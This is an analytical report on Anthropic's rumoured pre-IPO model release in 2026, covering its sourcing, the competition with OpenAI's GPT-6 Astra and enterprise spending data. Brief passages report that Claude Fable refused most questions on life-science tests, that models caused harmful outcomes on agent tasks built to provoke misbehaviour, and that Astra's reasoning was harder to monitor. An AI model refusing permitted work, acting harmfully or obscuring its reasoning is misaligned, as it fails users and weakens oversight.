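# Anthropic's reported plan to release a new AI model before its stock market listing (September 2026)

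## What are Anthropic, OpenAI, their models and a stock market listing?

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic was considering whether to release a new model before its first sale of shares to the public, according to three unnamed sources cited in *Exclusive-Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, a report published by the news agency Reuters on 18 September (Wang, Hu and Vinn, 2026). The sources described the release as a way to counter the momentum that Anthropic's rival OpenAI had gained since launching its model GPT-6 Astra. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic released a model called Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

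### Two rivals for business customers

Anthropic was founded in 2021, according to Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). Amodei and several of the other founders had worked at OpenAI. The company makes Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly carry out long computer tasks on their own. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it can make profits and sell shares, but its directors must weigh a public purpose stated in its charter alongside shareholders' financial interest. Anthropic (2026) describes itself as dedicated to securing the benefits of AI and mitigating its risks.

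Safety is also a selling point for Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), which reprints the Reuters story in full, describes a "safety-first identity" that has distinguished the company from its competitors. With that reputation, Anthropic has more to lose than most companies if it appears to rush out a model to keep up with a rival.

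OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought this kind of AI to a mass public. The two companies compete hardest in the enterprise market, the sale of AI tools to businesses, which Anthropic depends on more than OpenAI does. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* that Claude had a solid base of business users but was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". Anthropic has no consumer business of ChatGPT's size to fall back on if businesses start to switch suppliers.

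### Opus, Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells several Claude models at different prices and with different restrictions. Haiku is the small, cheap one and Sonnet is in the middle. Opus was the top of the range until the spring of 2026, and businesses still use it as their everyday model for demanding work. A more powerful class now ranks above Opus and has two names, Fable and Mythos.

The class began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but declined to put on general sale because it could be used for hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology companies and to more than 40 other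 organizations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair such flaws before attackers had tools of similar strength. It also said that it aimed in the longer term to offer models of this class to all its users, once it had safeguards good enough to block the dangerous uses.

That took about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from treating such a model as too disruptive for the public to selling a public version. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The difference is in the classifiers around Fable, which are separate AI systems that check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by harvesting its answers. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model (Opus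 4.8 at the time) answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* estimated that this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted, and only approved organizations could use it.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had set the filters broadly enough to catch some harmless requests, because its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could". The filters erred on the side of caution, but Anthropic already wanted to move quickly in June, well before Astra existed as a competitor. The launch was also disrupted when Anthropic suspended access to both models from 12 June until 1 July.

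Opus 5 followed on 24 July. Anthropic said it came close to Fable 5's intelligence at half the price, though Fable 5 is not better at every job. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the cheaper model beat Fable 5's best result on a test of operating a computer, at just over a third of the cost, but was well behind Mythos 5 at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse. Many businesses dislike this, and for a bank or a law firm with confidential files it can matter as much as a test score. Opus 5 does not have this condition, and its filters are looser.

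On 1 September, seventeen days before the Reuters report, Anthropic replaced its top models with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that these are again one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 went on general sale at an estimated 25% less than Fable 5 for typical workloads, while Mythos 5.1 went only to customers in Anthropic's trusted access programs. Companies can also buy Claude through AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS (2026) announced that eligible customers would be able to keep their data in a cloud environment they control, which partly answers the objection about the 30 days.

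| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organizations |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | All customers |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | All customers |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Approved organizations |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | All customers |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | All customers |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Approved organizations |

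When the sources spoke of a "new AI model", Anthropic's best one was less than three weeks old. But Anthropic released new Claude models often. Its *Release notes* list five Opus models between 24 November 2025 and 24 July 2026, with gaps of 73, 70, 42 and 57 days. The average gap is about 60 days, and Opus 5.5 appeared on 22 September, 60 days after Opus 5. Four gaps are a small sample, but anyone following the Opus line could have expected another model at about that time, whatever OpenAI did. This is a reason to be a little cautious about reading the release as a reaction to Astra.

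### Tokens, frontier models and open weights

Businesses that build Claude or GPT into their own software mostly pay by the token, a small piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Anthropic and OpenAI charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). Opus 5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, a programming job in which the model reads 200,000 tokens of code and writes 20,000 costs $1.50 ($1.00 for input and $0.50 for output). The same job would cost $3.00 on Fable 5, priced at $10 and $50 per million, and would have cost $7.50 on Mythos Preview, priced at $25 and $125.

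Large customers look at the cost of a completed task rather than the price per token, because a better model may use fewer tokens or succeed on the first attempt where a cheaper one needs three. A developer can therefore win business with a model that is no more capable than its rival's if it does the same work for less.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Models don't keep that status for long. Anthropic called Opus 4.5 its most powerful frontier model in November 2025, and by September 2026 it had released four newer versions of Opus alone. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were both frontier models when Reuters published its story.

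Anthropic also competes with developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds) anyone can download and run on their own machines. Claude and GPT-6 Astra are closed, so customers send their requests to the developer, or to a cloud company such as Amazon, and pay for each use. With an open-weight model, a company can run it themselves or pick the cheapest firm that offers to run it, which pushes prices down. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists a small model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for open-weight releases, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens outside peak hours. At those prices, the programming job above would cost about four cents. The DeepSeek model is much less capable than Opus or Fable, but plenty of office work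 does not need a frontier model, and investors told Reuters that open models might be a bigger challenge to Anthropic than OpenAI is.

### What a run rate measures

Private companies do not have to publish accounts, so most of the sales figures circulating in September were annualized run rates. A run rate takes recent revenue, usually one month's, and scales it up to a year. Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to The Straits Times. That is about $5.4 billion a month. OpenAI's run rate passed $40 billion in July, or about $3.3 billion a month.

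Anthropic's $65 billion run rate was much higher than the revenue it had already earned that year. At the end of 2025 its run rate was about $9 billion, or $750 million a month. If monthly revenue had then grown by a steady percentage to $5.4 billion, the company would have collected roughly $19 billion between January and July, less than a third of $65 billion. When a business grows this fast, its run rate may well be lower than its revenue over the next twelve months, but it overstates that revenue if growth stops or one large customer leaves. Run rates are useful for comparing two companies in the same month, provided that both count revenue in the same way.

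### What it means to go public

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Before it, the shares belong to founders, employees and private investors, who cannot easily sell them. Afterwards, the shares trade on a stock exchange, where anyone can buy them and the price changes daily with opinion about the company.

In the United States, the company must first register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The registration document, called an S-1, contains a prospectus describing the company's business, accounts and risks for potential buyers. A company may submit a draft confidentially and respond to the SEC's comments before making the document public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted such a draft, and said that this gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC had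 finished its review. The S-1 it published on 26 October included plans to list on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol ANT, but no price or number of shares.

The roadshow comes next. Over one or two weeks, the company and its banks present the offering to large investors and find out how many shares each would buy and at what price. They then set the price, and trading begins. Anthropic's S-1 was still confidential when Reuters published its report in September, so investors outside the company were judging it largely on run rates, press reports and how its models compared with OpenAI's.

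Anthropic's S-1 showed a net loss of $80.7 billion alongside revenue of $16.3 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributed almost all of that loss to accounting rules. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes, a form of debt, that convert into shares. As the shares rose in value, the company had to record the notes' growing value as a loss, although no cash had left its accounts. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, and had $131 billion in hand out of the $141 billion it had ever raised.

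Anthropic needs money because it has promised to spend heavily on computing power. Training frontier models and running them for customers takes enormous numbers of specialized chips in data centers, and developers reserve that capacity years ahead. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes a thriving business with a "$441 billion asterisk" and points to its growing commitments. The two writers are evidently counting different things, but even the smaller sum is more than three times Anthropic's cash in hand. Anthropic can meet such bills only if sales keep growing very fast or investors keep supplying capital. A stock market listing would give it access to much more capital than private investors can offer, and would also let employees and early backers sell their shares.

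Buyers of the new shares would have limited say in how Anthropic is run. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of share. The public would influence the company mainly through the share price and its need to raise more money from investors.

### The main dates in 2026

- **3 September:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
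- **12 September:** Amodei publishes an essay calling for slower growth in AI capabilities.
- **18 September:** Reuters reports that Anthropic is considering a new model ahead of its IPO.
- **22 September:** Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5.
- **26 October:** Anthropic files its S-1 publicly.

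## What did the September report say, and how well was it sourced?

Wang and colleagues took their central claim from three people they did not name or describe. They also drew on other unnamed people, investors who disagreed with one another, and public material such as Amodei's essay. The table lists the claims that depend on unnamed people, along with Anthropic's response.

| Claim | Reuters' source |
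|---|---|
| Anthropic is considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum | Three sources |
| Anthropic is evaluating the next model's safety as part of the decision | One person familiar with the matter |
| Some discussions concern how to balance spending on new models against profitability | People familiar with the company's thinking (no number given) |
| The IPO could move past the November midterm elections | Two people familiar with the matter |
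| Meta, a large customer, wants to use Anthropic's models less | People familiar with the matter (no number given) |
| Astra puts Anthropic's lead among businesses in doubt | Some investors; others disagreed |
| Anthropic's response | Declined to comment |

Some of these people may appear in the table more than once. Reuters calls the person who spoke about safety "one of the people familiar with the matter", which suggests that this was one of the original three. The two who discussed the IPO and those who described the spending debate could also have been among the three, so everything in the story about Anthropic's internal plans could come from as few as three people.

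The safety claim has only one source, but it is easy to believe. Anthropic routinely tests its models before release, so some evaluation would have been under way for any model close to launch. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published four days after the Reuters story, that outside evaluators, including the safety research groups Frontier Design and METR, had tested that model before its release. Outsiders could not check the unnamed person's further claim that the evaluation was part of the decision, which implies that a bad result could have delayed or stopped the launch.

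Anthropic had commercial reasons to hold back a new model as well as to rush one out in answer to a rival. Reuters' sources connected the debate over spending to rising interest rates, which make distant profits worth less today. A dollar of profit ten years away is worth about 68 cents now at an interest rate of 4%, but only about 56 cents at 6%. Investors who buy shares in a company with heavy costs and distant profits will therefore press it to earn money sooner, and new models are expensive to develop and run.

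The claim that the IPO could come after the midterms held up. On 4 September, Wang had reported, also from unnamed people, that Anthropic expected to complete the listing days before the vote. Two weeks later, two people said it could come afterward. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) appeared on 6 November, three days after the vote, when the roadshow was still a week away. But even an accurate account of a company's plans can turn out to be wrong about what it does. The sources for Wang's earlier story expected Anthropic to publish its prospectus in late September, though they cautioned that the plans could change, and the company published it on 26 October.

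### What the reporters added

Some of the most quoted parts of the story are the reporters' own analysis rather than their sources'. Reuters wrote, without attribution, that a launch "would test" whether Anthropic could defend its business market while keeping its safety-first identity. That analysis is reasonable, but nobody the reporters cite said that a new model would damage Anthropic's reputation for caution. The remark that the spending debate highlights growing pressure on AI companies is also the reporters' own.

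Reuters cited its sources for the statement that the timing of a launch aimed at a direct rival "follows" Amodei's call for a slowdown. The order of events was public knowledge, so it is unclear which part of the statement came from the sources. Reuters may have meant to attribute only the motive to them, that Anthropic was responding to competition. Or the sources may have brought up the contrast with Amodei's essay themselves, which would be more interesting, especially if any of them worked at Anthropic. Either way, none of them described the essay as a consideration in the company's deliberations.

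The headline suggests a closer link to the IPO than the report supports. The three sources gave competition with OpenAI as the reason for a launch, and the words "ahead of an expected IPO" describe only the timing. It is plausible that Anthropic also wanted to impress potential buyers of the shares, since some of them were worried about Astra, but Reuters did not report that anyone had given this as the purpose.

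### What the story left out

Reuters did not name the model, give a release date, or report that Anthropic had decided to launch anything. It also did not say what the model could do, what it would cost, or when work on it had begun.

Astra had been on sale for 15 days when the story appeared, and developing and testing a frontier model takes much longer than that. If Anthropic had a model nearly ready on 18 September, it had started work on it well before Astra came out. OpenAI's success could have affected the launch date, price or marketing, but it could hardly have been the reason Anthropic developed the model.

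Anthropic releases models so often that it must have been considering a release for most of the year, so a report that it was "considering" one adds little. The news in the Reuters story was the motive, which is also the hardest part for outsiders to verify.

In hindsight, Opus 5.5 is the obvious candidate for the model the sources meant, but the Reuters story would also fit other models. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026) described an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic had disclosed in a risk report on 14 August. It was stronger than Mythos 5, and Anthropic said at the time that it had no plans to release it. Users of X also thought they had spotted an unreleased model on 18 September, the day of the Reuters story. They believed that Claude was sending some requests meant for Fable 5.1 to a newer system, because the answers got facts right that Fable 5.1 got wrong.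 They called it Fable 5.2, according to 新智元's *Fable 5.5突袭上线！全网首测，真超级智能来了* (2026).

### One report, many headlines

Within three days the story had appeared in several countries and languages, but most outlets were republishing Reuters, so the wide coverage is not independent confirmation. Gulf Times' *Anthropic said to consider releasing new AI model ahead of IPO* (2026) is a nearly word-for-word reprint that credits Reuters. IT之家's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对OpenAI竞争压力* (2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng, is a translation that also credits Reuters and adds only conversions into yuan.

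The rewritten versions are less reliable than the reprints because they tend to drop the qualifications. *Anthropic considers launching new AI model in run-up to stock market listing* (Kitson, 2026), published by TechCentral.ie, credits Reuters and the news site Business AM, but does not mention that the claim came from three unnamed people or that Anthropic had declined to comment. Its phrase "urgency to roll out a new model" goes beyond anything in the Reuters story. Its subheading blames "falling corporate spending", but Reuters had reported no such fall. Reuters cited figures from the expense platform Ramp on how businesses divided their AI spending between models.

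Other outlets strengthened the link to the IPO. In France, Rahmoune (2026), in *Anthropic pourrait lancer un nouveau modèle IA*, kept the cautious "could" in the headline, but the website's summary said the model was also meant to reassure investors. 新智元's *Opus 5.5跨级偷袭！直扑GPT-6* (2026) went much further, telling Chinese readers that, according to foreign media, Anthropic had to release a blockbuster model before the IPO to restore the market's confidence. Three days earlier, the reported wording was that Anthropic "is considering" a release.

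In the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly weighs a new model, outside safety auditors*, added the auditors to the Reuters claim without naming a source for them in the headline or summary. This probably referred to a partnership that Anthropic had already announced and was no longer just weighing. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on the same day as the Reuters story, Anthropic said that the consulting firm Accenture would supply evaluators to work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The obvious weakness, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, is that Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding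 would be better. None of this is evidence about the unnamed model, since many details of how the evaluators would work were still undecided.

Hsiao also made a stronger claim than the reporters' "test", writing that Anthropic was reportedly "being asked to prove two opposite things at once": that it could compete, and that it was willing to move more slowly than it could. The investors in the Reuters story were asking about competition and profits, and none of them asked Anthropic to slow down.

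### The leaks on X

Separate evidence came from posts on X. Around 21 September an account called Lyra wrote that Anthropic was testing a model named Opus 5.5 and planned to release it on Tuesday, or possibly Monday. Another account posted prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 20% below those of Opus 5. 夕小瑶科技说's *曝 Claude 跳过 5.2，直奔 Opus 5.5，周二发布* collected these posts and noted that the previous week's rumors had been about an Opus 5.2.

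These posts were far more specific than the Reuters story, so they were easier to prove wrong. Anthropic released a model called Opus 5.5 that Tuesday, as Lyra had said it would. Lyra therefore probably had real information, though the release doesn't confirm the posts' other claims, such as the claim that the model already beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The release also supports Reuters' report that Anthropic had a new model nearly ready, but it doesn't support the reported motive. The posts were about a product and its price, and someone testing a model wouldn't necessarily know why the company chose its launch date.

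### How much can three anonymous sources establish?

Agreement among sources is strong evidence only if they learned what they know separately. Suppose that each of three people would be wrong one time in five. The chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 125 if they got their information independently, but still one in five if they are all repeating what the same banker told them. Reuters did not explain how its sources knew, or whether they had learned it separately. The reporters may well have asked, but readers have to trust that they did.

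The sources' accounts could plausibly share an origin, because many people were hearing about Anthropic's plans. Quartz (2026) reported in July that bankers from Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase were gauging investors' appetite for the shares. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street* says that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, had been answering investors' questions about competition and profit margins, and that people familiar with those meetings had talked to the broadcaster CNBC. It also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's executives had argued that continued model improvements would let the company keep charging a premium. An investor who had heard that argument would know that more models were coming, and might naturally describe the next one as an answer to Astra. Three such investors would agree even if none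 of them had seen the company make a decision.

Anthropic's refusal to comment is little evidence of whether the story was right. A spokesperson had also declined to comment on the IPO preparations in July, and US securities law restricts what a company can say in public around a share offering.

The people who might have known about the plan also had different reasons to talk. Anthropic's bankers and existing shareholders would benefit if buyers believed that Anthropic would soon respond to Astra. Investors hoping to buy at the IPO would benefit from doubts about Anthropic's lead, which could lower the price. An employee might have wanted to keep customers from switching to OpenAI, or to draw attention to a launch that they thought came too soon after Amodei's essay. Most of these motives would encourage someone to connect the new model with Astra, whether or not Anthropic's management did.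 The three sources are good evidence that a release was under discussion, but weaker evidence that OpenAI was the reason for it.

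## What was GPT-6 Astra, and were customers moving to it?

Business spending was shifting toward OpenAI in September 2026, and Astra sold quickly. But Anthropic was still ahead in Ramp's data late that month, and the two figures that worried investors come from customers who switch models more easily than most.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of organizations on 3 September, and to paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman also said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

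OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, focuses mainly on practical office work. Astra can operate ordinary software through the screen, for example to fill in forms, update customer records or test a website. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also produces documents, spreadsheets and slides that follow a company's templates. If an instruction is unclear, it is meant to ask a question only when the answer could change the result.

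A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so on long software engineering jobs, earlier models had to summarize their work whenever they reached that limit. Each summary could leave out something useful, such as the reason a fix had failed. To address this, OpenAI gave Astra the option in Codex, its coding tool, to keep notes as it works and search earlier parts of the job. The option was still experimental at launch.

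Astra is also very good at hacking. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and compares the phased release to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. With its safeguards removed, Astra could use previously unknown flaws to break into well-protected browsers and operating systems. The version on sale reviewed and repaired code but refused to write working attacks.

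Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5.1. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, called it "clearly OpenAI's Fable competitor". For some businesses, Astra also had advantages that had little to do with intelligence. Eligible developers could use it without OpenAI keeping their data, whereas Anthropic kept Fable traffic for 30 days. OpenAI also left Fable out of three life-science tests because Fable refused most of the questions. Fable might therefore have been of little use to a drug company for research, even at a lower price.

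### How it compared with Claude

OpenAI published Astra's scores beside those of several Claude models. The table shows a selection.

| Area | Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | No score given | 70.2% |
| Software engineering | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | 52.6% |
| Software engineering | DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1% | 67.4% | 73.7% |
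| Software engineering | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| Cybersecurity | ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Professional work | AutomationBench | 41.4% | 31.4% | 26.9% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 64.6% | 52.6% | 30.0% |
| Expert knowledge | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% | 63.6% |
| Mixed | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 | 63.1 |

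Astra's lead was largest in professional work, science and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity scores are a poor guide to the products customers could buy, because OpenAI tested Astra without its usual safeguards and, for Fable, used the score of Mythos, the restricted version of the same model. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 99.9% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

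The two models were much closer in programming. Opus 5 came within half a point of Astra on two of the three coding tests in the table, and it cost half as much. Claude still led on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, and on the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. A company had good reason to pay for Astra if it wanted an AI agent to work through its office software, but no obvious reason if it used Claude mainly to write code.

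Astra's safety results were also awkward for Anthropic, which markets itself as cautious. OpenAI tested the models on computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behavior, and Astra caused harmful or unintended outcomes in 2.4% of them, compared with 9.5% for Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Opus 5. This was OpenAI's own test, and the company also acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Still, a business choosing an agent to handle its customer records could now cite safety as a reason to pick OpenAI.

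### Whose spending does Ramp record?

The first of the investors' two figures came from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software to American businesses. The Straits Times reported that Astra accounted for about 13% of the enterprise AI spending Ramp tracked, and Claude Fable for about 8%.

Ramp has two sets of data on AI. The larger one, the Ramp AI Index, records which AI companies more than 85,000 businesses pay. It uses payments rather than surveys, and Ramp can match every payment to an itemized receipt or bill. The smaller set comes from businesses that use a Ramp product for managing token costs. They connect their AI provider accounts, and Ramp imports the usage and charges for each model. The 13% and 8% very probably come from this smaller set, which was also the source of Ramp's earlier figures on Fable.

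Both sets consist mostly of American companies, and Ramp acknowledges in its *Business Spending Report* (2026) that its customers are more "tech-forward" than typical US businesses. Ramp also misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. The businesses in the smaller set are more technical still, and Ramp warns that they do not represent all the AI spending it handles. OpenAI also included Astra in its existing ChatGPT plans, so an office could use it all day through those plans without adding to the model's share of token spending.

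Even so, 13% is impressive for a model that had been out for about two weeks. Fable cost the same and had been available since June, apart from an interruption of less than three weeks. Astra was clearly in demand among businesses willing to pay for the most expensive models.

### One model against one model

Astra and Fable together made up about 21% of the spending in Ramp's figures, and Anthropic's customers mostly preferred Opus to Fable. In Ramp's July breakdown, which Willison reproduced, Opus 4.8 was the most popular Claude model with 28.0% of spending, followed by Sonnet 4.6 with 8.3% and then Fable. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reported that Fable 5 took just 11.4% of the money businesses spent on Anthropic's models in its first month back on sale. Ramp concluded that Fable had reached the limit of what businesses would pay for better performance.

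The company totals therefore look quite different from the comparison between Astra and Fable. In the week ending 25 September, 51.3% of the token spending Ramp recorded went to Anthropic and 44.2% to OpenAI. That week included the first days of Opus 5.5 and two cheaper GPT-6 models. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026) reported that OpenAI released those two models minutes after Opus 5.5. The totals may have been somewhat different a week earlier, when investors were worrying about Astra.

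Comparing only the top models would have been just as misleading in July, when businesses spent about 75% as much on Fable 5 as on GPT-5.6 Sol, although Anthropic was well ahead overall.

Ramp's July figures make it possible to estimate by how much. For every $100 businesses spent on OpenAI's models, they spent $23 on Sol and about three quarters as much, or $17, on Anthropic's Fable. If that $17 was 11.4% of spending on Anthropic's models, the Anthropic total was about $150, or about 60% of what these businesses spent on the two companies. By the week ending 25 September, Anthropic's share was about 54%.

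By this estimate, OpenAI gained about six percentage points in two months, so the investors' worry had a basis. The estimate is rough because Ramp rounded some of the July figures and the group of businesses changes as new ones join. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in July, so some of the gain may have come before Astra.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from customers moving their spending away from Anthropic. Astra's list price was well above that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so an OpenAI customer who upgraded and used the same number of tokens would have spent much more. Such upgrades would have raised OpenAI's share of spending even if no company had left Anthropic. The September data partly fit this explanation. OpenAI had 44.2% of spending but only 40.2% of tokens, and its customers paid an average of $0.80 per million tokens, compared with $0.73 for Anthropic's. These averages are far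 below the list prices of the top models because most businesses also use cheaper models, and because developers charge much less for text a model has already processed.

Ramp's larger data set shows a smaller change. In September, 43.8% of its businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. OpenAI had gained 1.1 points since August and Anthropic 0.2, so the gap narrowed from about 4 points to about 3. The Decoder pointed out that this measure counts paying companies, not how much they spend. A business that moved most of its work from Claude to Astra but kept a few Claude subscriptions would therefore count as a customer of both.

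The top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of both companies' enterprise revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Among businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee in September, while the typical firm in the top 1% spent more than $9,500. If a few of those top firms changed their main supplier, spending figures would shift sharply but customer counts would barely change.

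### What OpenRouter shows

OpenRouter gives developers access to models from many companies through one account. Reuters reported that in the week before its story, OpenRouter's users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

That record is for spending. OpenAI had led Anthropic in OpenRouter's ranking by usage as recently as December 2025, nine months earlier, according to AI Directory. Measuring by spending favors companies whose customers use expensive models, and OpenAI had just released its most expensive model of this generation.

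OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market. *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics*, by the research firm Sacra, explains that the company passes on each model's price and adds a fee of about 5% to 5.5%. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* put OpenRouter's annualized revenue at $140 million in July. If all of that came from the fee, customers were spending between $2.5 billion and $2.8 billion a year through OpenRouter. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of more than $105 billion that month. OpenRouter would have handled less than 3% of their sales even if its users had bought only their models, and its users also buy from many other developers.

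OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) describes them as developers who can switch models quickly and compare price and performance every day, and cautions that OpenRouter "is not the whole AI economy". A bank with a two-year contract for Claude, or a company that buys its staff Claude subscriptions, does not appear in these figures. Many developers will also pay just to try a much-discussed new model, so one week's lead could partly reflect curiosity.

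OpenRouter is still a useful early signal because its customers can switch models within days and with almost no effort, while a large company may take months. Astra's success with them meant that slower customers might follow, unless Anthropic released something better first.

### Why other investors were not worried

Some investors told Reuters that Astra was not a significant threat to Anthropic. They included existing shareholders, who had an interest in saying so, and people who expected to buy into both companies' IPOs.

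They pointed first to the size of Anthropic's lead. Based on the two companies' July run rates, OpenAI would have needed to grow by more than 60% to catch up, even if Anthropic had stopped growing. Two good weeks for Astra could not narrow that gap much. But Anthropic's run rate had grown about sevenfold since the end of 2025, so a lead in this industry can appear, and presumably disappear, within a year.

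These investors also argued that large companies take a long time to replace a supplier. The argument has some merit, because such companies usually have to review a new supplier's security, negotiate a contract and retrain staff. OpenAI had also left Astra off by default for its enterprise customers, so an administrator at each company had to enable it. A week after the launch, OpenAI tried to reassure businesses in a second announcement titled *GPT-6 Astra*, saying they would not need to reorganize their data or build special connections before the model was useful.

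Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, sees much less of an obstacle. He wrote in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that OpenAI's Codex did the same tasks as Claude for less money and that the cost of switching between the models was "minimal". Many businesses would not need a new supplier. In September, 55.9% of the companies in Ramp's index paid for AI, 43.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. The last two figures add up to 84.4%, so at least 28.5% of the companies must have paid both, which is more than half of those that paid for AI. Amazon's cloud service also sells both Claude and Astra, so its customers could try one in place of the other without changing suppliers.

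Anthropic's rise suggests that businesses add AI suppliers more readily than they drop them. About 9% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic in May 2025, and AI Directory reports that this share grew by about 26 percentage points over the next twelve months. OpenAI's share fell by only one point over the same period. The investors were probably right that few large companies would abandon Claude because of Astra. But Anthropic earns much of its money by the token, so it would lose revenue if customers kept Claude but sent some of their work to another supplier.

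The investors' remaining argument was that developers would keep overtaking one another as they released new models. Tunguz says large jumps in the best score on the Intelligence Index come about once a quarter, and he expects each new top model to win less of the market than the one before as companies settle on one or two suppliers. Leads on OpenRouter have been short. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that by 30 November, Google had moved ahead of Anthropic there for a day.

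If leads are temporary, Astra was less dangerous to Anthropic, but Anthropic's own position was also less secure. The argument also depends on Anthropic continuing to release better models, so an investor who found it reassuring was counting on a launch like the one Reuters described.

### Cheaper models

The investors worried about open-weight models, many of them Chinese, mainly because of price. Astra and Claude cost about the same, and open-weight models could undercut both.

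Cheap models already handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter. Tunguz found that six models accounted for 80% of the volume in the week of 10 August, at an average price of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5. Their performance was about 77% of that of the best models. Sacra attributes much of this to developers moving easy and moderately difficult work to open models, especially Chinese ones.

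Cheaper models can process most of a developer's tokens but account for little of its spending. If a developer sent 80% of its tokens to models costing $0.50 and 20% to Fable at $20, Fable would account for about 91% of its spending. Anthropic could therefore lose most of the routine work on a platform like OpenRouter and keep most of the revenue, as long as customers still wanted an expensive model for difficult work.

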